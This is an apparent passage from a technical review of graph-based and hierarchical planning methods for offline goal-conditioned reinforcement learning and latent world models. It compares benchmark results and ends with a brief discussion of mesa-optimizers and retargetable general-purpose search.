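Averaged over the six rows, HIQL alone succeeds 22% of the time. Search raises this to 77% with the learned distance and to 70% with the straight-line distance.

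Straight-line distances probably work so well because the planner uses short hops. A hop shorter than τ can pass through a wall only if the wall is thinner than the distance the agent covers in τ steps. With thicker walls, a chain of short hops has to follow the corridors. Emmons and colleagues' thin-walled maze would be much harder for this planner.

Another version of the planner linked each state to its k nearest neighbors by straight-line distance instead of penalizing long edges. The table shows HIQL's results in the giant mazes with stitch recordings. TTGS scored about 77% there with either body in the same experiment.

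| k | Ant success | Ant episodes with no route | Humanoid success | Humanoid episodes with no route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 100% | 28.1 | 64% |
| 10 | 29.2 | 60% | 59.4 | 0% |
| 20 | 66.6 | 0% | 18.8 | 0% |
| 50 | 9.6 | 0% | 3.2 | 0% |

Linking each node to too few neighbors disconnects the graph, and linking it to too many adds shortcuts through walls. The best number of neighbors, k, also differs between the two bodies. Fixing k doesn't limit the length of the links, and in these mazes limiting their length seems to matter more than whether the distances are learned.

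Opryshko and colleagues conclude that ordinary value functions already contain enough local geometry for planning. The maze results support this, but straight-line distances between coordinates contain most of the same geometry. Agents that see only images provide better evidence because they have no coordinates to measure. In the large ant maze with stitch recordings, search with the learned distance raised image-based HIQL's success rate from 28.7% to 66.4%, and in the giant one from 0.2% to 32.2%. Agents controlling the humanoid from images almost never succeeded, with or without search.

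### Manipulation and the hop ratio

On four robot-arm manipulation tasks, search raised GCIQL's success by no more than 2 points. Opryshko and colleagues write that for TTGS to help, the task must require the agent to join parts of different recordings over a long distance, the policy must be reliable over short distances, and the dataset must contain states between the start and the goal. They believe the manipulation tasks don't meet the last condition.

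They propose a way to check this without running the agent. The largest hop ratio is

ρ = (longest hop on the planned route) / (direct estimate from start to goal),

where the hops include those from the start to the first stored state and from the last stored state to the goal. If the direct estimate is 500 steps and the longest hop is 20, ρ is 0.04. If the direct estimate is 100 and the longest hop is 50, ρ is 0.5, and the planner has left half of the trip in one piece.

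| Task | ρ | GCIQL alone | GCIQL with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant, stitch | 0.04 | 0.0 | 98.0 |
| Ant, giant, stitch | 0.08 | 0.0 | 32.7 |
| Humanoid, giant, stitch | 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Point, medium, stitch | 0.22 | 18.2 | 44.0 |
| Drawer, window and buttons | 0.46 | 50 | 52 |
| Three cubes | 0.47 | 4 | 4 |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 6 | 0.62 | 10 | 10 |

A ratio of about 0.4 separates the tasks where search helped from those where it didn't, except for the humanoid, whose policy fails over short distances. But every task below 0.4 is a maze and every task above it involves a robot arm. Any measure that distinguishes mazes from manipulation would separate them equally well, so the ratio still needs to be tested on mazes alone or manipulation tasks alone.

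A high ratio can also mean that useful intermediate states exist but the value function overestimates how far away they are. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge this when they suggest improving the value function so that it assigns such states reachable distances.

*Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found another problem with graph routes in manipulation. The base system plans with a frozen world model, a network that predicts the result of each action. One task was to push a T-shaped block to a goal 150 steps away. The system succeeded 5% of the time when it aimed straight at the goal and 30% when it aimed at nearby states on a graph route. Many hops on these routes jumped between recordings, typically moving the block by 22 pixels although no recorded push connected the two positions. Counting each jump as three recorded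 moves when choosing a route raised success to 71%. Graph search can therefore help a frozen system handle objects, at least when the recordings contain the necessary pushes and the route follows them.

### Training a representation for the graph

Baek, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, also searched a graph of recorded states, but they trained both the distance and the policy for this purpose. Their method, GAS, first trains an encoder ψ so that the straight-line distance between two encoded states matches the number of steps between them:

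d(s, g) = ‖ψ(s) - ψ(g)‖.

Training uses the same expectile loss as HIQL. The learned distance always obeys the triangle inequality, but it is symmetric, so it can't represent that dropping off a ledge is easier than climbing it.

GAS then filters the states by how efficiently the recorded agent was travelling. For each state, it finds the state H steps later in the recording and the first later state whose learned distance from it is at least H. Both lie in nearly the same direction in the latent space if the agent was travelling efficiently, but often in different directions if it was wandering. GAS keeps a state only if the cosine of the angle between the two directions is high. A threshold of 0.99 leaves 2% to 8% of the states, depending on the dataset. GAS groups these into evenly spaced clusters, uses the cluster centers as nodes, and connects nodes at most H apart.

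At test time, Dijkstra's algorithm runs once from the goal to find the remaining distance from every node. At each step, the agent heads for the node within distance H that gives the shortest total route to the goal, so it can change its route after any action without a new search. The policy receives only the direction to that node in the latent space. It is trained on recorded trips whose learned length is H, which is also the length of the graph's longest edges.

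In the giant ant maze with stitch recordings, the filter raised GAS's success rate from 75.3% to 88.3%. In the large maze with explore recordings, which contain a lot of aimless movement, it raised the rate from 75.4% to 94.2%. Opryshko and colleagues found that the filter didn't work well with ordinary value functions.

In Baek and colleagues' tests, GAS scored 73.6% on the task with a drawer, a window and buttons, compared with 50.4% for GCIQL alone. TTGS raised GCIQL's success on this task by only 2 points. Both methods use the same recordings, so missing states may not fully explain why TTGS helps so little there. GAS's policy also seems to matter. When Baek and colleagues trained it on states a fixed number of steps ahead, instead of a fixed learned distance, success on this task fell to 17.6%. In the giant ant maze with stitch recordings, the same change lowered success by only about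 2 points. A frozen policy can't be trained to fit the graph's hops in this way.

Opryshko and colleagues compared TTGS with results from GAS's official code. All the scores below are for giant mazes.

| Body and recordings | HIQL with TTGS | OTA with TTGS | GAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, navigate | 65.8 | 68.5 | 76.0 |
| Ant, stitch | 78.6 | 71.0 | 86.2 |
| Ant, stitch, images | 32.2 | 35.2 | 51.9 |
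| Humanoid, navigate | 85.3 | 92.8 | 85.7 |
| Humanoid, stitch | 78.1 | 88.8 | 82.4 |

GAS does better with the ant, and OTA with TTGS does better with the humanoid. Opryshko and colleagues also ran GAS and TTGS with settings chosen for the ant. In the giant point and humanoid mazes, GAS scored between 0% and 14%, while HIQL with TTGS scored between 68% and 78%. The test was easier for TTGS because it already used its ant settings on three of those four datasets.

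Outside the mazes, the graph can be a disadvantage for GAS when it learns from images. *QHyer* (2026) introduced a network that models sequences of states and actions without a graph. On the task with the drawer, window and buttons, the network scored 96% from images, compared with 54% for GAS. GAS did better in the giant ant maze with stitch recordings, scoring 88% to the network's 70%.

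## Planning when outcomes depend on chance (Branch-aware Graph Planning, 2026)

The graph planners described so far assume that the agent can follow an edge whenever it chooses. This assumption fails when the same action can have different results, as with OGBench's teleporters. Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting failure a path mirage, in which a few lucky recordings make an unreliable route look short, so the agent keeps choosing it. Unlike a wormhole, which comes from an error in a distance estimate, a path mirage comes from steps that really happened. Their method, Branch-aware Graph Planning (BGP), looks for places where the recordings diverge and penalizes a route for the bad outcomes that may follow.

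### How luck shortens a route

Suppose the agent can take a safe route of 40 steps or walk 10 steps to a teleporter with three equally likely exits. One exit is 5 steps from the goal, one is 60 steps away, and one is a dead end. A recorded trip through the first exit is 15 steps long, but a third of attempts take 70 steps and another third never reach the goal.

The apparent length of the teleporter route depends on how the learner combines these outcomes. The table uses γ = 0.99 and converts each value to a distance.

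| How the learner combines the outcomes | Apparent length in steps |
|---|---|
| Average of the three values | 79 |
| Expectile loss, τ = 0.7 | 55 |
| Expectile loss, τ = 0.9 | 29 |
| Best recorded outcome only | 15 |

HIQL's usual setting of 0.7 makes the teleporter route look shorter than it should, though still longer than the safe one. At 0.9, the teleporter route looks better. If the discount factor γ is below about 0.96, even a correct average favors the teleporter, because arriving early is then worth so much more than arriving late.

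The last row describes methods that build long distances by chaining recorded steps, such as Transitive RL. *GTRL* proves that the basic form of this update converges to the value of the luckiest route, and that more data doesn't correct the error. In its example, a teleporter leads with equal probability to a state one step from the goal or to a ten-step corridor. The update gives a distance of 2 steps, while the correct value corresponds to 6.4 steps. Joining two correct values can't produce a value that is too high, so the error must come from treating a single recorded step as one the agent can repeat at will.

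GTRL corrects the training instead of adding a planner. It averages over what followed each action, using goals drawn from the whole dataset so that the choice of goal doesn't depend on how that step turned out. It also gives less weight to relabelled goals that the agent was lucky to get near. On four teleport tasks, GTRL's average success rate was 42.2%, compared with 32.5% for Transitive RL.

### Nodes where recordings diverge

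BGP first trains a Transformer, a network that predicts sequences, on the recordings. From a state s_t, it predicts the next action and state, then the ones after that, up to n = 5 steps ahead. Each prediction is a Gaussian with a mean and a spread. The uncertainty score of the state is

U(s_t) = H₀ + γH₁ + γ²H₂ + γ³H₃ + γ⁴H₄,

where H_l is the entropy of the prediction l steps later, a measure of how spread out it is. If the spread in one coordinate grows from 0.1 to 10, the entropy rises by log 100, or about 4.6. A single Gaussian can't represent three separate exits, but it has to become very wide to cover them, so the score should still be high near a teleporter.

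The method keeps the states with the highest scores, usually the top 1% to 20% in the state-based mazes, and groups them into 50 to 200 clusters. The recorded state nearest each cluster's center becomes a node. The method then assigns each remaining recorded state to its nearest cluster.

The score doesn't distinguish random outcomes from differences in what agents chose to do. Since the network also predicts actions, an ordinary junction gets a high score if some recorded agents turned left there and others turned right. Bae and colleagues treat both junctions and teleporters as branching, although the agent can choose its direction at a junction but not its exit from a teleporter. This gives the planner useful nodes in ordinary mazes but makes the score a poor test of whether the environment is random.

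### Charging an edge for what may follow

Planning uses two graphs with the same nodes. In the first, each edge's length is the learned distance between the nodes it connects, -V(v, w). The distance d(s, g) from any state s to the goal g is the length of the shortest path between them in this graph, or infinity if there is no path.

The second graph produces the route. Its cost for going from node v_i to node v_j is

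e_g(v_i, v_j) = average of max(0, d(s_k, g) - d(s_i, g)),

where s_i is a state in the cluster of v_i, and s_k is a state in one of the clusters that recorded agents reached after v_j. These must be clusters reached soon afterwards, because over a whole recording almost any node could eventually lead to a dead end.

In the example, the first graph includes the lucky exit, which puts the start 15 steps from the goal. The three exits are 5 steps, 60 steps and infinitely far from the goal, so they change that distance by -10, +45 and infinity. The average change is infinite, so the planner removes the edge to the teleporter, leaving the safe route.

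The formula doesn't match the paper's description of it. It takes the larger of 0 and the change, so the cost can never be negative, but the paper describes an edge that brings the agent closer as having a negative cost. An appendix repeats this description and adds a constant to every edge to make the costs non-negative, as Dijkstra's algorithm requires, but the printed formula already meets that requirement without the constant.

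The two versions can rank routes differently. Suppose the exits were 5, 10 and 20 steps from the goal, so the distance changed by -10, -5 and +5. The printed formula gives a cost of about 1.7, because good outcomes can't offset the bad one. If negative costs are allowed, the average is -3.3 and the edge counts as progress.

Adding a constant to every edge weight also penalizes routes with more edges, which can change which route is best. Two edges with weight -5 total -10, and four edges with weight -4 total -16, so the second route is better. Adding 5 to every edge changes the totals to 0 and 4, which makes the first route better. The paper doesn't make clear which version produced the results. Both versions remove an edge that can lead to a dead end, which is probably what matters most in the teleport mazes.

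An infinite cost also stays infinite however unlikely the bad outcome is. If a teleporter led to a dead end once in a thousand attempts and the recordings included that one case, the planner would avoid the teleporter even if the safe route were ten times as long. This suits a benchmark that scores arrivals rather than speed, but it would work badly where every route carries some small risk of failure.

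The costs depend on the goal, so the method must recompute them for each new goal. If the goal is inside the dead end, an agent that lands at another exit can still reach it by walking back to a teleporter and trying again. Bae and colleagues report that the planner keeps teleporter edges when a goal requires them.

### Training on short segments

BGP trains a HIQL agent to travel between nodes. It cuts each recording wherever the agent moves from one cluster to another, then joins three consecutive pieces into a training window. The steps and goals come from the same window, so values never have to spread over long distances or across many random events.

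This probably makes the first graph more optimistic about teleporters. When a goal lies just beyond one exit, nearly all the windows that contain it are ones in which the agent came out of that exit. The value function is therefore trained mostly on short trips to the goal and seldom on attempts that ended elsewhere. GTRL uses goals from the whole dataset to avoid this bias, and its success on random tasks fell by up to 20 points without them. In BGP, the second graph has to correct the optimism.

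### Results with and without teleporters

The next table gives success rates in ordinary mazes, with Graph-Assisted Stitching (GAS) as the comparison planner.

| Body, maze and recordings | HIQL | GAS | BGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large, navigate | 91 | 93 | 90 |
| Ant, large, stitch | 67 | 96 | 93 |
| Ant, large, explore | 4 | 94 | 97 |
| Ant, giant, navigate | 65 | 78 | 88 |
| Ant, giant, stitch | 2 | 88 | 88 |
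| Point, giant, navigate | 46 | 3 | 96 |
| Point, giant, stitch | 0 | 0 | 99 |

For the ant, BGP is clearly ahead of GAS only in the giant maze with navigate recordings. Test-Time Graph Search barely improved any frozen policy on that dataset, so the gain may come from retraining the policy on short segments. In the giant humanoid mazes, BGP scored 75% with navigate recordings and 69% with stitch recordings, below the 85% and 78% that Opryshko and colleagues got by adding search to HIQL.

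The teleport results are very different. The middle column shows the best score of any other method in the comparisons by Bae and colleagues and by Park and colleagues, who created the benchmark.

| Body and recordings | HIQL | Best other method | BGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, navigate | 42 | 53 | 90 |
| Ant, stitch | 36 | 39 | 92 |
| Ant, explore | 34 | 53 | 93 |
| Point, navigate | 18 | 45 | 99 |
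| Point, stitch | 34 | 44 | 98 |

The teleport maze is the same size as the large one, where BGP's ant scored 90%, 93% and 97% on the corresponding datasets. The teleporters therefore barely lowered its scores, while HIQL's score with navigate recordings fell from 91% to 42%. Over the four navigate and stitch tasks, BGP averages 95% and GTRL 42%, even though GTRL was tested on the easier version, where the goal is only a position.

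Some of the comparison scores look like copying errors. Bae and colleagues list GAS at 39%, 39% and 32% for the ant in the teleport mazes, but these figures and their standard deviations are identical to the ones Park and colleagues published for GCIVL, a method without a planner. This leaves no trustworthy score for GAS with the ant in these mazes. Four scores for contrastive reinforcement learning with the point agent also match GCIVL's exactly. The errors can't account for BGP's lead, since no method in Park and colleagues' table exceeds 53% in a teleport maze.

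Some of BGP's improvement comes from tuning. The tables report its results with the best settings for each dataset. For the ant in the teleport maze with navigate recordings, Bae and colleagues simulated a search over 60 combinations of settings. An agent with one randomly chosen combination would succeed 65% of the time on average. Tuning would raise this to 80% after 35 test episodes and 84% after 200. Even 65% beats the best earlier score of 53%, but the 95% interval for a single random choice runs from 12% to 88%. An agent limited to recorded data would also have no test episodes to tune on.

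Another experiment varied the number of teleporter entrances from none to four, with new recordings collected for each version. With stitch recordings, HIQL failed when there were no teleporters but succeeded about a third of the time when there were, by relying on chance. With four entrances, BGP succeeded about 90% of the time, about 10 percentage points more than without segmented training.

### Which parts matter

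Bae and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method and averaged the ant's results over the navigate and stitch recordings in the teleport maze.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 91.2% |
| Uncertainty over one step instead of five | 86.7% |
| Training on whole recordings | 84.4% |
| Nodes chosen at random | 69.4% |
| Goal distance from a single value estimate | 46.8% |
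| Ordinary distances as edge costs | 44.3% |

The new edge cost makes the largest difference. The agent succeeds far more often with random nodes and the new cost than with carefully chosen nodes and ordinary costs. Good nodes also help, because the cost can account for a teleporter only if some node represents the area around it.

Replacing the first graph with a single value estimate hurts performance almost as much. One likely reason is that a discounted value has a lower limit, so the planner treats a dead end as very far away instead of unreachable and keeps the edge. Segmented training also doesn't train the value function on distant goals, so this replacement hurts more than it would for an ordinary agent.

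### Fixed paths and plans that react

BGP gives the agent a list of nodes to reach in order, and Bae and colleagues don't describe any replanning. When they used ordinary edge costs, the planner often sent the agent through teleporters, with a success rate of around 33%, which is the chance of coming out of one particular exit. Only one of the three exits is a dead end, so an agent that could continue from either of the other two should do better.

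In the worked example, a fixed path through the lucky exit succeeds a third of the time if the agent gives up at any other exit. If the agent replans after it comes out, it can also take the 60-step detour from the second exit, which raises success to two thirds. Replanning can't help if the agent comes out at a dead end, whereas the safe route always succeeds.

Research on planning under uncertainty has long studied this approach. According to *POrTAL* (2025), FF-Replan usually assumes that each action will have its most likely result and finds the shortest plan on that basis. It follows the plan until something goes wrong, then replans from scratch. Suppose a robot is looking for a cup that is probably on a desk but may be on a kitchen table along the way. With FF-Replan, the robot will generally go to the desk first and come back to the table if the cup isn't there. A better plan would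 have the robot check the table as it passes. *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* (2017) notes that almost no replanning algorithm can guarantee much about the quality of its plans. Its own replanner still found successful policies very quickly in problems with dead ends when the researchers carefully chose which outcomes it considered.

A plan that takes reactions into account chooses the next node for every place the agent might end up. With P(k | v, w) as the probability of ending up at node k after heading from v to w, the expected number of remaining steps is

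D(v) = min over w of [ c(v, w) + sum over k of P(k | v, w) · D(k) ],

where c(v, w) is the number of steps the move takes. If every move has one certain result, this is an ordinary shortest-path problem. With a dead end among the exits, the expected time through the teleporter is infinite, so this rule also takes the safe route.

The rules can give different results when no exit is a dead end. If the third exit were 20 steps from the goal, trips through the teleporter would take 15, 70 or 30 steps, an average of 38.3. An agent that could react to its exit would do slightly better on average with the teleporter than with the 40-step route. BGP's printed formula would assign about 16.7 to the edge leading to the teleporter, because it counts the distance lost at the bad exits but not the distance gained at the good one.

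Reacting matters most when the agent has to use a teleporter. If only one of three equally likely exits leads to the goal and the agent can always walk back, it needs three attempts on average. A fixed list of nodes contains only the successful attempt, so each time the agent comes out of a different exit, it needs a new plan or a policy that finds its own way back.

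## Searching over predicted futures (hierarchical latent world models, 2026)

Nearly all the planners described so far depend on a trained policy to choose actions. An agent with a latent world model can plan without one by searching over action sequences and picking the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Like a goal-conditioned policy, this search works well for nearby goals and badly for distant ones, and the remedies are similar. Researchers have retrained the distance function, added a higher-level search that chooses subgoals, and trained networks to supply the subgoals instead.

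### Planning, acting and planning again

An encoder E turns an image s into a vector z = E(s), and a predictor F predicts the next vector from the current vector and an action. Most models in this section are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to predict the vectors of future images instead of their pixels. They train on recorded images and actions, without rewards.

To plan, the agent encodes the current image and an image of the goal as z₁ and z_g. It then looks for the h actions that minimize

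‖F(a₁, …, a_h; z₁) - z_g‖,

where F(a₁, …, a_h; z₁) is the predicted vector after all h actions. The predictor gets there one step at a time, with each prediction serving as the input to the next. Some planners measure the gap as a straight line and others add up the absolute differences, but training doesn't teach either measure to count steps. The full loop, which engineers call model predictive control, runs as follows:

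1. Encode the current image and the goal image.
2. Search for the action sequence whose predicted end is closest to the goal, usually with the cross-entropy method.
3. Carry out the first few actions of the best sequence.
4. Take a new image and start again.

Replanning lets the agent recover from a bad prediction, but the predictions still have to match the environment it is in. Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, tested world models after changing the tasks' colors, shapes or physics, or degrading the camera images. Updating the predictor after each real step raised the success rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points over a frozen model. The gain was 13.5 points when the updates also favored models in which the candidate plans end near the goal. But both kinds of update lowered the success rate in a two-room navigation task.

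### Why straight-line distance misleads

Suppose an agent has to push a block to the left but is standing on the block's left side. It must first go around to the right side. Cheng, Zhang and Wang (2026) make this point in *SAGE* when explaining why planners need subgoals. For simplicity, let the latent vector contain only the horizontal positions of the agent and the block.

| Situation | Agent | Block | Straight-line distance to the goal |
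|---|---|---|---|
| Start | -4 | 0 | 10.8 |
| Agent moves left, away from the block | -8 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Agent goes around to the right side | 2 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Goal | -8 | -10 | 0 |

If the search looks ahead only as far as the trip around the block, it will choose to move left, because that brings the agent closer to its position in the goal image. From there, every short plan looks worse than staying put.

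A search that looked far enough ahead to include the push would find the right plan, even with straight-line distance. But long plans are hard to find, and their outcomes are hard to predict. In Push-T, a standard simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block, each action is two numbers, so a 75-step plan requires choosing 150 numbers. Prediction errors also build up with each step. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that DINO-WM, a planner that searches this way, succeeded 84% of the time when the goal was 25 steps away and 17% when it was 75 steps away.

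### Training the latent distance as a value function

The distance itself can be improved. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, define

V(s, g) = -‖E(s) - E(g)‖

and train the encoder so that V approximates the goal-conditioned value function, with a reward of -1 per step and the same expectile loss as HIQL. A search that minimizes the latent distance then maximizes the estimated value. In another version, they replace the straight-line distance with the quasimetric network used in QRL.

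The test tasks were crossing a room through a door in a wall, with small or large steps, and navigating small mazes whose layouts did not appear in training. The table gives the percentage of successful plans.

| Encoder training | Wall, small steps | Wall, large steps | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 55 | 89 | 54 |
| Value, straight-line distance | 63 | 94 | 49 |
| Value, quasimetric | 71 | 96 | 63 |
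| Value with quasimetric, plus prediction | 61 | 85 | 43 |

The quasimetric version did best in every test. Its lead over prediction alone is clear in the wall tasks, with 200 trials each, but its 9-point lead in the maze comes from only 80 trials and could be due to chance. Training the encoder on prediction and values together worked worse than training it on values and fitting the predictor afterwards.

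Destrade and colleagues think the learned values are still inaccurate over long distances, partly because of discounting and partly because training rarely covers distant pairs. They suggest a hierarchy of latent spaces as a remedy.

In *Temporal-Distance-JEPA*, Bai and Xiong (2026) train a separate distance to match the number of recorded steps between two images. On Push-T, this distance had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the step count, compared with 0.65 for straight-line distance in LeWM, the world model they started from.

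Better ordering didn't always lead to better plans. In two simple navigation and reaching tasks, the learned distance raised success from 97.4% to 100% and from 96% to 97%, but success was already too high to leave much room for improvement. On Push-T, planning with the learned distance succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 86% for straight-line distance in the same retrained network. Nearly all the failures came after the agent had touched the block, when success depends on the block's exact position and angle. Retraining still helped when planning used straight-line distance, raising success at moving a cube from 68% with the original network to 82.2% with the retrained one.

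### Two levels of search

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* introduced HWM, a planner that keeps an untrained distance and adds another search above the existing one. HWM trains two predictors on the same latent space. The lower predictor F₁ predicts in short steps, and the upper predictor F₂ predicts in longer ones. Each of F₂'s steps depends on a macro-action, a short vector that another network produces by compressing a series of actions.

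The upper search looks for the macro-actions l₁, …, l_H that minimize

‖z_g - F₂(l₁, …, l_H; z₁)‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences. The predicted state after the first macro-action, z̃₁, becomes the subgoal. The lower search then looks for the ordinary actions that minimize

‖z̃₁ - F₁(a₁, …, a_h; z₁)‖₁.

The agent carries out the first few of these actions, and both searches start again from the new image. In the block example, the upper search can look far enough ahead to include the push. If the subgoal it produces shows the agent on the right side of the block, going around the block brings the agent closer to that subgoal.

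The upper search has few numbers to optimize because a macro-action has only four on the robot arm and eight in the mazes. Forming macro-actions by joining the ordinary actions end to end instead lowered success in the longest mazes from 83% to 37%. The search also keeps every number within the middle 96% of its training values so the upper predictor doesn't receive unfamiliar inputs. LEAP's penalty on unlikely vectors has the same purpose.

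The researchers added the upper search to three existing world models. One of these models controlled a real Franka robot arm after training on about 130 hours of recordings from other robots. The maze layouts were all new to the agent. Maze lengths are given in grid cells.

| Task | One level | Two levels | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, pick up and place a cup | 0 | 70 | – |
| Robot arm, pick up and place a box | 0 | 60 | – |
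| Robot arm, open or close a drawer | 30 | 70 | – |
| Push-T, 25 steps | 84 | 89 | 55 |
| Push-T, 50 steps | 55 | 78 | 30 |
| Push-T, 75 steps | 17 | 61 | 20 |
| Maze, 5–8 cells | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| Maze, 9–12 cells | 84 | 95 | 73 |
| Maze, 13–16 cells | 44 | 83 | 48 |

On the robot arm, the one-level planner never picked up and placed an object by itself. With a hand-made image of the grasp as a subgoal, it succeeded 80% of the time with both objects. The lower model could therefore predict the movements well enough, and the planner lacked only a good subgoal, much as HIQL did in the oracle experiment.

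The gain in the longest mazes is less certain, because the paper's comparison of model sizes lists what appears to be the same one-level planner at 63% instead of 44%. That would cut the gain from 39 points to 20. Larger one-level models did no better than small ones in either Push-T or the mazes.

The researchers also varied the amount of search and measured planning time. The paper's abstract reports a saving of up to a factor of three from using two levels, while its maze section and the project page for *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* give a factor of four. The two-level search had no such saving in the Push-T tests shown in the table. For goals 75 steps away, the one-level search made 300,000 predictions for its first plan (1,000 sequences of 15 predictions in each of 20 rounds). The two-level search made 240,000, half of them with a network three times as large.

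### Networks that supply the subgoals

SAGE replaces the upper search with a trained network. Given the agent's recent history, the goal and a number of steps τ, the network predicts a subgoal, which is the latent state the agent should reach τ steps later. Another network proposes action sequences for reaching the subgoal. The frozen world model predicts where each sequence ends, and the cross-entropy method improves the sequences that end closest to the subgoal. The agent carries out all τ actions, usually 15 to 25, before planning again.

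Cheng and colleagues swapped out parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table shows success rates for goals 150 steps away.

| Action proposals | Target for scoring | Search | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Final goal | Yes | 4.7 | 20.7 |
| Learned, for the final goal | Final goal | Yes | 10.7 | 41.3 |
| Random | Subgoal | Yes | 58.7 | 51.3 |
| Learned, for the subgoal | Final goal | Yes | 6.7 | 36.7 |
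| Learned, for the subgoal | None | No | 16.0 | 1.3 |
| Learned, for the subgoal | Subgoal | Yes | 64.7 | 67.3 |

On Push-T, changing only the target from the final goal to a subgoal produces most of the improvement. Learned proposals matter more for the cube. On full episodes of LIBERO, a more realistic set of simulated robot-arm tasks, SAGE raised success from 0% to 48.7% in one group of tasks and 58% in another. But the results depend on the world model. With DINO-WM in place of LeWM and a smaller search budget, SAGE reached only 8.7% on Push-T at 150 steps, but 88% with the cube.

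The subgoal network in *FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) predicts the state 25 steps later from only the present or recent states, with no goal as input. It was trained on successful Push-T demonstrations, which all end with the block in the same target position, so the goal is implicit in the training data. The lower-level search then finds actions that lead to each predicted state. The table compares the better of two versions, a diffusion model, with LeWM's one-level search, which is given a goal image.

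| Starting position | LeWM | FF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps before the end of a demonstration | 94.5 | 96.1 |
| 75 steps before the end | 3.5 | 91.8 |
| Random | 0.0 | 82.4 |

These scores aren't comparable with SAGE's, because SAGE has to reach a different block position in each trial, while FF-JEPA would need new demonstrations for a new target position. Generating the subgoals took about 0.24 seconds per 25 steps, compared with 0.93 seconds for the lower-level search. A simpler version that predicts a single future took 0.002 seconds and did nearly as well from random starts, scoring 81.3%.

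### A trained head in place of the upper search

Xiang and Liu (2026), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models*, compared search with a trained network more directly by replacing HWM's upper search and keeping both of its predictors unchanged. They used versions of HWM released in October 2026 with its successor, *H-JEPA* (2026), which gives each level its own latent space. The upper search in this release uses gradients to update macro-actions up to 72,000 times per decision.

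The replacement is a small network, or head, with two hidden layers. It takes the current state, the goal and the number of upper steps left, and outputs a vector used in place of a macro-action. The frozen upper predictor turns this vector into a subgoal, and the lower search finds the actions as before. Xiang and Liu trained the head on recorded trajectories, with the last state of each segment as the goal. The training penalizes differences between predicted and recorded states, with extra weight on the final state. It uses no plans from the search as examples.

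Each benchmark has 50 fixed tasks, and the scores are averages over three separately trained world models.

| Benchmark | HWM with upper search | HWM with trained head | H-JEPA, two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 51.3 | 70.4 | 46.7 |
| Push-T | 48.7 | 48.7 | 40.7 |
| FourRoom | 72.0 | 100.0 | 78.7 |
| AntMaze | 35.3 | 71.1 | 37.3 |

The head scored 19 to 36 points higher on three benchmarks, improving results with all three world models, and tied on Push-T. For a batch of 50 tasks, the upper level had taken 26 to 1,964 seconds. With the head it took less than 0.7 seconds, and it was more than a hundred times faster on every benchmark. The whole evaluation became only 1.28 to 4.39 times faster, because the lower search still had to run. Xiang and Liu timed one pair of runs per benchmark. Training a head took between 7 and 32 minutes.

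The upper search may do worse because it scores a plan only by how close its end is to the goal, so a plan can score well even if it begins with a subgoal the agent can't reach. The head instead learned from states that recorded agents passed through. The search may also find macro-actions for which the upper predictor is wrong, as LEAP's optimizer did with images. The macro-actions were not the obstacle, since the head scored 73.3% on Cube with one of the world models when Xiang and Liu made it choose from the same four-number macro-actions as the search, which scored 48%.

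Even the upper predictor contributed little on most benchmarks. A version of the head that output the subgoal directly, much like HIQL's upper policy, did about as well on Cube, Push-T and FourRoom. It did worse only on AntMaze (59.3% against 70.7%), and Xiang and Liu don't treat that gap as conclusive because each version had three training runs.

The test may have favored the head on Cube and Push-T. On those tasks, the released lower search includes a term that rewards agreement with the upper search's macro-actions. Xiang and Liu switched it off for every method because the head produces no macro-actions. This doesn't affect the two largest gains, on FourRoom and AntMaze, where the released settings don't use the term.

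Every version in the comparison still searched for its actions, and Xiang and Liu didn't test a trained policy in place of the lower search, so their results don't show that an agent can do without search. The closest evidence comes from SAGE, whose success rate at 150 steps fell sharply on both tasks when Cheng and colleagues carried out the learned action proposals without any search. Their network had to commit to 15 actions at a time, so the success rate might have fallen less with a policy that could react after every step.

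The lower search can't make up for bad subgoals, either. When Xiang and Liu replaced the upper level with evenly spaced points on a straight line through the latent space, the success rate was at most 4.7% on every benchmark.

Search might also have an advantage in places that differ from the training data. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, two-level search beat HIQL by 35 points in the longest of the new mazes. Xiang and Liu didn't test their head on that benchmark, so we don't know whether it would still beat the upper-level search in new layouts.

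## Does adding a planner make a cleaner example of retargetable general-purpose search?

HWM, the two-level world-model planner, can get its subgoals from a lengthy search or from a small trained network. In either case, a user can set a new goal by changing the goal image. The definitions of retargetable search in use differ on whether both versions qualify.

### What each definition requires

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Because this definition depends on what happens inside the system, behavior alone can't show whether something is an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. A person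 did the searching earlier, when looking for a design that would work.

Planning algorithms are optimizers under this definition, and a trained network can be one too. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of TreeQN, a value network with a built-in tree search, and suggest that an ordinary value network could learn a similar search during training. They call an optimizer learned this way a mesa-optimizer.

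Wentworth's 2022 definition of general-purpose search depends on the range of goals and the quality of the plans. An optimizer in Hubinger's sense may have a single fixed objective, in which case it would not be general-purpose. Wentworth expects efficient search to work mostly with constraints, heuristics and subproblems, and his definition doesn't require comparing whole plans.

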